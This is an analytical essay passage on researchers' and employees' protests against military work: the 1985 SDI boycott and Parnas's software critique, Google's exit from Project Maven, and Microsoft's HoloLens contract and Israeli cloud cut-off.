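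Gray did not forbid his professors to take the money. Francis Low, MIT's provost and one of the two physicists Gottfried had approached in 1968, explained that academic freedom let them choose their own projects, so long as the contracts did not restrict publication or access. Accepting a grant, he said, implied no institutional position. Cornell also made researchers state in their proposals that sponsors could not use the university's name in publicity. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, thought this useless. "No set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement", he told Physics Today. If Ionson was right about how Congress would react, Mermin was right too, because a legislator would notice that Cornell was taking part and would probably never read the disclaimer. Neither man offered evidence that university participation had changed any vote.

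### The pledge

In June 1985, Cornell postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge, which organisers later combined with a similar one from the University of Illinois. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They also warned, in text reproduced by the American Physical Society, that participants would lend their institution's name to "a program of dubious scientific validity" just when officials wanted prestigious universities to help win over Congress. The pledge was a direct response to the use of universities that Ionson had described.

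Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the boycott pledge by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. That October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* gave a total of nearly 7,000, including nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments. The organisers supplied all of these figures.

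Signing could cost scientists research money. A physicist who helped organise the petition at one university said in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, an October 1985 newspaper report, that refusing the money "probably will hurt them", because other research funds were shrinking. Theorists whom SDI would never have funded gave up no money by signing. Speaking out carried a separate risk. Donald Hicks told senators at his confirmation hearing for a senior Pentagon post that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". Scientists who heard that might have kept quiet about other problems as well, though nobody seems to have measured this.

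Scientists at industrial and government laboratories signed a separate petition that called for limits on SDI but did not promise to refuse its money, because employees there seldom chose their funding and such a promise could have meant resigning. More than 2,000 current and former staff had signed it by October 1986. The two petitions expressed similar doubts, and the difference in what signers promised reflected their jobs more than the strength of their beliefs.

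Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who had "deep concern" about the programme's goals, urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. A public list can put pressure on scientists by showing which colleagues have signed and which have not, so the number of signatures may overstate how many would have refused the money on their own.

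A random survey gives a better picture of opinion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, by then a leading opponent of SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 members of the American Physical Society. The physicists called the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54 percent to 29, and opposed deploying such a system by 62 to 23. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21, so the pledge went well beyond what most physicists thought necessary. General hostility to weapons or to Reagan does not explain the opposition, since more of the physicists approved than disapproved of Trident submarines and Stealth bombers, and 47 percent approved of Reagan's overall performance.

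It is harder to say how much of the opposition was technical. Two-thirds of the physicists thought SDI unlikely to protect the whole population, while 62 percent of the public had said in January 1985 that such a system could work. But *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), a statement of refusal, called the programme both "technically dubious and politically unwise", and the physicist Hans Bethe also gave both kinds of reason. Edward Teller, SDI's best-known scientific supporter, told the Los Angeles Times (*Bitter Debate*) that the arguments were "primarily political and philosophical, not technical". A signature on a pledge that gives both reasons doesn't show which one persuaded the signer. David Parnas's resignation is better evidence of technical opposition because he gave only technical reasons.

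### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons development in general. In 1985 SDI officials appointed him, at $1,000 a day, to a panel on the computing needed to manage a battle against incoming missiles. He attended one meeting and resigned on 28 June. In his letter, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985), he wrote that he could not in good conscience "accept further payment for useless effort".

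Parnas enclosed eight short essays, which a computing journal reprinted as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The argument begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous mathematical functions describe most traditional machines, so a small change in input produces a correspondingly small change in output. Engineers can therefore test a machine at some points and trust it in between. Software has too many separate states for anyone to test them all, and a tiny change can produce entirely different behaviour. Computer hardware has many states too, but engineers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test completely, and software has no such repetition.

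Programmers deal with errors by releasing a program, watching it fail in use and correcting it. Parnas recalled that soldiers in Vietnam had used computers in trucks with debugging notes on the walls. SDI's designers could not work this way, because only a nuclear attack would test the system under realistic conditions, and the attack would be over before anyone could repair the program. The software would also have to tell warheads from enemy decoys within strict deadlines, using whichever sensors and computers had survived.

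Mathematical proof could not guarantee that the software would work either. Researchers could prove that a small program met its specification, the exact description of what it should do, but SDI's software would be much larger. A proof also cannot show that the specification itself is right, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to be confident of specifying the software correctly. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

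This claim is about what people could know, so it would hold even if the software happened to work. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) argued that a country that could not trust its missile defence would have to keep its nuclear deterrent, so SDI could not free anyone from the fear of nuclear weapons.

### The replies

The SDI official who had received the letter, Commander James Offutt, conceded that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would be unreliable. But he told Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, that SDI was a research programme and that he was convinced computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, was more cautious, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, "I'm not convinced that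 it's either feasible or infeasible".

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) gave the panel's full answer in December. It concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that might be available within several years, provided that SDI changed its design. Contractors had planned the weapons first and treated the software as something to add later. The panel wanted small groups of satellites that could fight with little coordination, because tight coordination would cause many of the difficulties and improve performance by only about 20 percent in some cases. Engineers could then test a few parts and infer how the whole system would behave.

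The panel admitted that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. People trusted those because one missile's failure generally doesn't cause another's. The comparison supports the panel's case on failures that spread from one part of the system to another. It helps much less if every satellite runs the same program with the same mistake, or if the enemy's decoys differ from those in the simulation. A shield that is supposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete must also stop nearly every incoming missile, whereas a deterrent can still work if many of its missiles fail.

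But the panel was now defending a more limited shield. It did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect", and valued them mainly because they would make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Parnas and the panel could both be right, since they were judging different goals, but the goal the public had heard was Reagan's.

In a letter that July, the computer scientist John McCarthy, who was not on the panel, wrote that such critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985). The charge fits Parnas poorly because he was an expert on the claim he disputed. It is worth checking whether the same is true of any expert who leaves in protest, including the safety researchers who resigned in 2026.

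Parnas's resignation reached people whom his advice to the panel might not have. He wrote to Reagan's science adviser within days. In September an official on the National Security Council staff gave the letter and several of the essays to John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, before a meeting on whether SDI was technically possible. The expert Poindexter was due to meet was an SDI adviser and a protégé of Teller's. The White House file shows that officials took the objection seriously enough to want an answer, but not that it changed their minds. Because Parnas had called the plan unworkable, they could look for a technical answer, as the panel did with its new design, whereas no redesign of Poseidon would have satisfied an MIT student who thought the war was wrong.

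### Colleagues who doubted the goal and took the money

Parnas's last essay was about people who agreed with him but kept working on the project. He wrote that colleagues had told him in several discussions that they knew the software "could not be built" but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. In his letter, he described the money "dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meeting and said that almost everyone he knew in the defence business saw a new "pot of gold". Others simply enjoyed the puzzles. He admitted that he too liked money and technical challenges.

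He asked whether this was honest, given that Americans were paying for the programme because of the hope it offered, but he said he was no expert on morals and left the question open. He objected instead to the waste, arguing that the officials who chose the projects were too committed to SDI to judge its research and that good work would do better under independent scientists.

This is one man's account, written as he quit, and he did not name the colleagues. Some people who took the money may have shared Seitz's view that the question was still open, which is a respectable reason to do research. Others may have had no view on it. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, used SDI funds for pioneering work on semiconductor crystals. Charles reported that for Shealy the programme wasn't about shooting down missiles.

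If Parnas reported his colleagues' views accurately, though, they show that experts can judge a justification false and still stay. His colleagues apparently felt responsible for their research but not for the government's false promise. The pledge's signers thought that taking the money helped to keep the promise believable, and so did Ionson, by his own account of what universities would add.

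## Google and Project Maven, 2018

Most Google employees did not know their company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon drone project, until about five months after it signed the contract. When they found out in early 2018, they protested against both the work and the secrecy, and Google let the contract lapse.

### What Maven did and how staff found out

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than human analysts could watch. Maven used machine learning, in which engineers train software on labelled images until it can recognise similar objects in new ones. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that broke the story, reported that the first goal was to detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. Maven also let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went.

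Special operators in Somalia found an early version of Project Maven's software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. The software later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. Several senior engineers learned of the project early and objected internally. Around the same time, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from others on a network. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military work. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) described their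 refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests. In late February 2018, an employee wrote about Maven on the company's internal social network without permission. The news spread among staff, and Gizmodo published its story in March.

### Small, open-source and non-offensive

Google relied mainly on the limited-use argument. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was running a pilot project to provide "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's machine-learning software, which anyone can download for free, and APIs let other programs use it. The spokesperson added that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

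Company emails gave a larger figure. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted a September 2017 email from Aileen Black of the defence sales team: "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months". She added that, as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, though Black could have meant the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven's suppliers.

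Either way, Greene's figure was too low, and it didn't reflect what made the deal attractive. Black connected Maven to the Defense Department's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently a reference to JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. She called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

The open-source description was also incomplete. According to an internal timeline, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and engineers kept refining it with the military, including its user interface. The open-source software was free, and the Pentagon's $15 million also paid for the work of Google's engineers.

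Whether the work was "non-offensive" depends on whether one counts only what Google's software did or also how the military could use the results. The software marked objects in video and did not fire weapons. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, always denied that it was a weapons project. Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019) noted that the drones collecting the video were unarmed, but that the analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. Before Google signed, Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, told an industry conference that people and computers would work together to help weapon systems detect objects.

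The military later used Maven for targeting. An Army corps began testing it for this in 2020, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps passed the Ukrainians as many as 267 potential targets in one day, according to Kraus. By then Google had left and Palantir had largely built the platform, so the later targeting does not make Google's 2018 statement false, though it shows that employees had good reason to worry about where the project was heading.

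The emails also show executives planning how to keep AI out of the news. Business Insider reported that Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, told the head of defence sales to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". Li feared that journalists would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons and spoil the "Humanistic AI" image that she and Greene had been promoting. Her advice concerned publicity and is not evidence that she thought Google was building weapons.

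Black wanted to disclose the deal. She warned that Google's part "will eventually get out" and asked whether it would be better to release the news "on our terms". The contract barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent, and Black wrote that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. Shanahan later said the government had been willing to talk and that Google had made a "strategic decision" not to.

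On 8 June 2018, eight days after The Intercept published the emails, Greene wrote to staff about a "trust issue". She admitted, "In speaking about Maven, I did not always have accurate information", and said the $9 million figure was wrong. She regretted not correcting it sooner, but said that in the "current climate of leaks" a correction would have reached the press and started another round of coverage.

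The original error may have been honest, in which case it casts doubt on what Greene knew rather than on her integrity. Her delay in correcting it is more damaging because, by her own account, she let employees go on believing a false number to avoid bad publicity.

### The letter and the resignations

In their letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, staff wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and announce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April 2018, and *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that the total eventually reached nearly 5,000. Bloomberg estimated that 4,000 signers were roughly 5 percent of full-time staff.

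The signers answered several arguments for the contract in advance. They wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). This rejects the elected-government argument, at least as a complete excuse for the supplier. They also argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement did not make the work any less risky for Google, because its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its billions of users set it apart (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

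Some executives defended Maven as support for "our" military, but this argument did not always persuade a global workforce. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that it was "such a betrayal". She had no vote in the American elections that were supposed to hold the military accountable. Asaro, writing for a group of outside academics who backed the employees, asked whether a global company should help "bolster one country’s military dominance".

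About a dozen people resigned in protest, according to Gizmodo (2018). Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, put the number at dozens, but Gizmodo had spoken to several of those leaving and learned the contents of an internal document listing their reasons. Some objected to algorithms doing potentially lethal work, or to any military work. Others said executives had become less open and less interested in objections. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity also contributed to some of the departures.

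The false $9 million figure cannot have caused most of the employee protest, because the letter was circulating by April and Gizmodo reported the resignations in mid-May, before The Intercept published the emails with the larger contract figures. Secrecy may have contributed, since employees complained about it at the time. But the letter's signers asked Google to stay out of war altogether, so an accurate announcement in 2017 would probably not have satisfied them.

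### What the AI Principles ruled out

Greene told a staff meeting in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until it had them. Fortune (2018), citing Defense One, reported that she regretted that the company had taken the contract before writing any. On 1 June she announced that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on", a phrase The Washington Times (2018) attributed to a source familiar with the meeting.

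Six days later Google published *AI at Google: our principles*. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, those that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and those whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would actively govern its research and products.

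The weapons pledge clearly ruled out weapons but was ambiguous about related technology. Software that sorts drone video could help someone choose a target, but a lawyer could argue that its principal purpose is to save analysts time, or that it does not "directly" facilitate injury. The surveillance pledge depended on "internationally accepted norms" that the document did not list. Under these rules, Google could plausibly have approved Maven in 2017, which it was already describing as non-offensive.

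Nor did the document promise to leave the defence market. Google said that it would continue to work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue, and that it would look for more such work. The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", which might have covered some of these. (Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025.)

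The withdrawal from Maven was also incomplete. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. He said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. This was consistent with the principles, which distinguished general-purpose tools from custom ones, but an employee who had objected to contributing to drone surveillance at all could reasonably feel misled. Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards, with a different company maintaining them.

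### Why Google gave way

Employees and many reporters credited the protest for Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Pichai disagreed. "We don't run the company by referendum", he said later that year, explaining that he had listened to people who actually worked on AI. The two accounts overlap, because AI researchers could influence him in a way that 5 percent of the staff could not. A small group of engineers had already delayed military business by refusing to build the air gap, although Bloomberg noted that Google could easily have found others to do the job.

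Employees predicted in their letter that Google's "ability to compete for talent" would suffer, and managers had some reason to take this seriously. A few employees refused to interview job candidates during the dispute, and one person who resigned told Gizmodo, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". But none of this shows that fewer people applied or accepted offers, and Dow's experience with its recruiters is a reason not to assume such a decline.

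The leaked emails may have hastened the announcement of a decision that Google's executives had already reached. The Intercept published the emails on 31 May, and Greene announced the end of the contract the next day. A company would probably not make such a decision overnight, and Google had already told The New York Times that week that its coming principles would rule out AI in weaponry. Greene's reason for leaving the $9 million figure uncorrected is better evidence that managers feared the press, because it comes from one of them.

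Low revenue alone cannot explain Google's withdrawal from Maven, because the prospect of larger Pentagon contracts was a financial reason to stay. However, $15 million over 18 months was a small sum for Google to give up, and it could do so without abandoning the larger market. In June it was still pursuing other Defense Department cloud contracts. Walker later described the withdrawal as pressing "the reset button" on "a discrete contract". *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) reported that by November 2021 Google was again seeking the kind of lucrative Pentagon project it had given up three years earlier.

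Google most likely gave up the Maven contract because employees made a small deal more trouble than it was worth. Much of the press coverage relied on documents and accounts from inside the company, so it was partly a result of the protest rather than a separate cause. Microsoft kept its army contract when employees protested, which suggests that employee pressure works only when a company's leaders are already willing to give up the contract.

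### The charge that Google had abandoned national defence

Critics in Washington accused Google of refusing to help its own country while doing business in China. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, Senator Josh Hawley said that Google, "an American company, supposedly", was refusing to work with the Defense Department. *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019), from Hawley's office, reported that the acting defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed that Google's work in China was directly benefiting the Chinese military. Robert Work, who had approved Maven as deputy defence secretary, claimed only that Google's AI research in China would benefit that military indirectly.

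Google still did some work for the Pentagon, contrary to Senator Josh Hawley's claim that it refused all such work. In November 2019 Google's Kent Walker listed projects in cybersecurity, health care, business automation and the detection of faked videos, and said, "we are eager to do more". Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) also named Peter Thiel of Palantir, a Google rival, among those promoting the idea that Google opposed national security work. Palantir stood to gain from that idea, since its own work on Maven helped revive its business with the Pentagon.

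The critics had a stronger argument about China. Walker said that Google had limited its operations there to advertising and open-source research. But in 2018 it had also worked on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for Chinese users, which it later dropped. That work was hard to explain because Google had just cited its principles in declining an American contract.

One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. Without the delay to Maven, he wrote, they "would have been alive". Maven was disrupted in early 2020, when Apple bought the company that had taken over Google's algorithms and ended its work for the project. Better software might have warned the drone's operators, who had no help from Maven that day, but the delay alone doesn't show whether it would have recognised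 these civilians in time. The claim also leaves out Apple's part and the years that other suppliers had to catch up.

Shanahan said Google had finished the contract and delivered products he was "very pleased with". He also said some engineers on the project had felt "almost a little bit ostracized" by colleagues who disapproved of it. If so, the open debate Google encouraged was uncomfortable for people on both sides, and employees who supported the work may have kept quiet.

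### Internal discussion after Maven

Google had an unusually open culture before 2018. Employees ran tens of thousands of mailing lists and message boards, and could question executives at a weekly meeting called TGIF. At one meeting, an engineer who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell managers that Maven was wrong. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question there gave her a powerful voice. Organisers then made sure that someone asked about Maven every week.

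Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google later "very much started to crack down on internal communication" (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). She said the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that it is now harder for staff to organise. Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Because Laura Nolan had left the company, she may know of some of these changes only second-hand.

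In 2019 Google gave Kowitt other reasons for the changes it had made. New guidelines banned slurs and references to sex acts in work documents, and required every online group to have a trained moderator. The company said it wanted to reduce uncivil behaviour, which had been common. After an engineer's 2017 memo about women in technology, people leaked employees' comments to right-wing websites, and some of those employees received violent threats. Google also said that with more than 100,000 employees across its parent company, Alphabet, it had outgrown TGIF as the place to settle every issue.

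Leaks damaged the meetings as well. In August 2018 someone leaked an executive discussion of Dragonfly to a New York Times reporter, who posted it online as it happened. Liz Fong-Jones, a prominent employee activist, opposed leaking product plans because it gave managers a strong reason to share less. Greene's silence about the $9 million figure supports her point. But the secrecy over Maven came first, and employees who could not get direct answers inside the company had more reason to talk to reporters.

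Google's annual staff survey is a rare measure of trust before and after the dispute. In the 2018 survey, 74 percent of respondents said they had confidence in Pichai and his management team, down 18 percentage points from the year before. Maven probably contributed to the drop, but so may have Dragonfly and the news that Google had paid a departing executive $90 million despite finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. That payment set off a walkout by 20,000 employees in November 2018, about four times as many as signed the Maven letter. The published figure does not separate employees who opposed military work from those who supported it.

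How a company treats objectors matters more to its safety culture than how many people sign a petition. In April 2019 two organisers of the walkout accused Google of retaliating against them. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, had also opposed Maven and said she was told to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied any retaliation. Five years later it fired 28 employees after a protest over an Israeli contract, saying they had physically impeded colleagues and refused to leave the premises (Fortune, 2024). Punishing obstruction is different from punishing an opinion, but employees who were not involved may not see the difference.

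Many of the organisers were site reliability engineers, who keep Google's most important services running. When something fails, they write a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for the cause without punishing whoever made the mistake. Tariq Yusuf, a privacy engineer, told Kowitt that retaliation would destroy the safety that lets people raise such problems: "The whole process breaks down." Yusuf was describing a risk and had no figures to show that this had happened. Counts of the technical problems engineers reported before and after the new rules would be a better test of whether it had than the number of people who still protest.

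## Microsoft: army headsets and the Israeli military's cloud

In 2018, while Google was leaving Project Maven, Microsoft's leaders promised to keep supplying the American military, and they kept that promise when employees objected to an army headset. In 2025 they cut off part of the Israeli military, four months after announcing that they had found no evidence of misuse. The headset dispute was moral, because both sides knew what the device was for, while the Israeli dispute was largely about facts. Microsoft had promised its customers not to look at the data that could have settled those facts.

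### Smith's case for staying

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published his defence of military work on 26 October 2018, while the company was bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. He and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had discussed it with staff the day before, and Associated Press (2018) reported that Smith conceded some were still uneasy. His first reason, quoted by The Register (2018), was that "we believe in the strong defence of the United States".

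Smith also made the elected-government argument, that civilians control the American military. He then made the influence argument, telling Versano and Heath (2018), "We think we'll be more persuasive if we're engaged", and noted that Microsoft had sued the federal government several times over surveillance and immigration. The lawsuits are good evidence that the company would oppose its customer, but it didn't need a military contract to file them.

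In October Smith had treated AI weapons as an unsettled ethical question, but soon afterwards he told a defence forum that the military would get "all the technology we create. Full stop", according to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military*. Taken literally, this means Microsoft would not withhold any of its technology from the military, whatever the ethical objection.

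*Microsoft employees with ethical concerns of military tech use* (The Sociable, 2018) reports that Smith offered to let objectors move to other projects. This required little of Microsoft and gave objectors no say over the contract.

### The headset

A month after Smith's post, the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that lays digital images over the wearer's view of the world. The adapted headset would show soldiers maps, night-vision imagery and targeting information. The Army publicly listed greater lethality among the project's aims.

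In February 2019 a group of employees published a letter to Nadella and Smith. They wrote, "We did not sign up to develop weapons", and asked the company to cancel the contract, stop all weapons development and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. They also rejected Smith's offer of a transfer, because workers often don't know how the company will use their work. A transfer also could not take back the work some engineers had done on HoloLens for architects, surgeons and gamers before the Army contract existed.

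Nadella answered within days, telling CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". He added that the matter was not for one company to decide arbitrarily, or for 50 or 100 of its employees to decide.

The argument applies better to the headset than to secret work, because Congress funded the programme openly, saw the test results and could refuse more money. But Nadella's "we" did not include employees who could not vote in American elections.

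Just over 50 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees had signed the letter when it appeared, and more than 200 had signed later. About 5 percent of Google's full-time staff had signed the Maven letter. Microsoft's leaders had also committed themselves publicly four months earlier, and the contract was worth about 30 times what Google expected from its first 18 months on Maven. Any of these differences could explain why Microsoft kept the contract.

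In March 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them in 2022 reported headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut the money for further purchases. Microsoft handed the programme to the defence firm Anduril in February 2025 but stayed on as its cloud supplier. So the democratic oversight that Nadella relied on did work, though Congress objected to the headset's performance rather than its purpose.

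### "No evidence to date"

The second dispute began during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. In 2024 Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid, which campaigns against the company's Israeli contracts (The National, 2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which rents storage and computing power to customers. In April 2025 two protesters disrupted the company's 50th-anniversary event, and one called its head of AI a "war profiteer" (Windows Report's *Microsoft releases statement amidst Israel Gaza situation*).

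Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 May, confirming that it sold Israel's defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It had also given the government limited emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. After an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

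Microsoft also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers. Admitting these limits was more candid than a flat denial, but neither applied to the data that caused controversy three months later, which was stored on Azure in Microsoft's own data centres. A careful reader of the statement could reasonably have assumed that the reviewers had checked there.

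### A million calls an hour

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with an Israeli-Palestinian outlet and a Hebrew-language one. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had since 2022 used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

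+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that before this, the unit could keep the calls of tens of thousands of people it had defined as suspects. With Azure it could record almost anyone, keep the calls for about a month and listen to them later if a person became of interest. Three sources from the unit said the system had helped officers prepare airstrikes, and several said it had prevented attacks on Israelis. According to the leaked files, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, was stored in the Netherlands, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

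It is less clear who at Microsoft knew about the phone calls. Nadella met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, in late 2021. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. According to company records seen by The Guardian, Nadella suggested that the unit work gradually towards putting 70 percent of its data on Azure. The records refer to the data as sensitive intelligence, but Sariel does not appear to have mentioned phone calls. Nadella may therefore not have known about the calls, though the records show that he personally supported the project more than Microsoft acknowledged.

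Documents suggest that engineers lower in the company understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. They had instructions not to name Unit 8200. An engineer who doesn't know who the customer is can't ask to move to other work, a weakness the HoloLens letter had identified in Smith's offer.

The Israeli military said it acted under international law and that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. +972 Magazine reported that, after the article appeared, the military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. The denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the defence ministry.

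### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

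The reviewers never opened the military's files. They read Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and found enough there for the company to act. Some accounts overstate what Microsoft confirmed. Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the company had determined its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group, wrote in a shareholder proposal that Microsoft had confirmed the storage of surveillance data. Microsoft has not said whether the recordings helped anyone choose targets.

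Smith's explanation also differed from the one Nadella gave in 2019. "Microsoft is not a government or a country", he wrote, and like every company it decides what to offer its customers. Israel's defence ministry answers to an elected government, so Microsoft was now withholding technology from the kind of institution Nadella had said it would supply. The company can reasonably reply that its ban on mass surveillance of civilians applies to every customer, but then an election does not settle whether Microsoft should supply a country's military. The elected-government argument was especially weak here because the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit recorded could not vote in Israeli elections.

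The effect on surveillance may have been small. Microsoft later cited reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work and other Israeli contracts.

### The dismissals

Before Smith announced the cut-off, Microsoft had fired several of the most visible employee protesters. In October 2024 it fired two organisers of a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, citing internal policy. After the anniversary event it fired one of the two protesters, telling her that she had sought notoriety and maximum disruption, and ended the other's notice period early. It also fired an engineer who interrupted Nadella's keynote in May 2025.

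In August 2025, protesters camped at Microsoft's Redmond headquarters, and some later occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees over two days, citing serious breaches of company policy and saying the demonstrations had created safety concerns. Smith said the people in his office had shut others out and left phones behind as crude listening devices.

Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) said the four firings appeared retaliatory and might deter staff from reporting human rights harms. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had asked the FBI to help track protests, flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" and deleted some posts about the protests. Microsoft had said earlier that it was limiting mass political emails sent to employees who had not asked for them.

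Microsoft fired the four less than a month before it confirmed part of what the protesters had been saying. An employer can fairly dismiss people for occupying an office even if their complaint is accurate, but colleagues could conclude either that they should avoid sit-ins or that they should avoid the subject altogether. Comparing the number of concerns staff raised about other military and police customers before and after that August would help show which they concluded.

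### When the supplier cannot check

When a company says it found no evidence of misuse, the value of that statement depends on how likely its search was to find any. Suppose someone thinks misuse is as likely as not. If a review would catch it nine times in ten, a clean result should lower that estimate from 50 percent to about 9. If the review would catch it only one time in five, the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent. Microsoft's May statement gave readers too little information to tell which kind of review it described.

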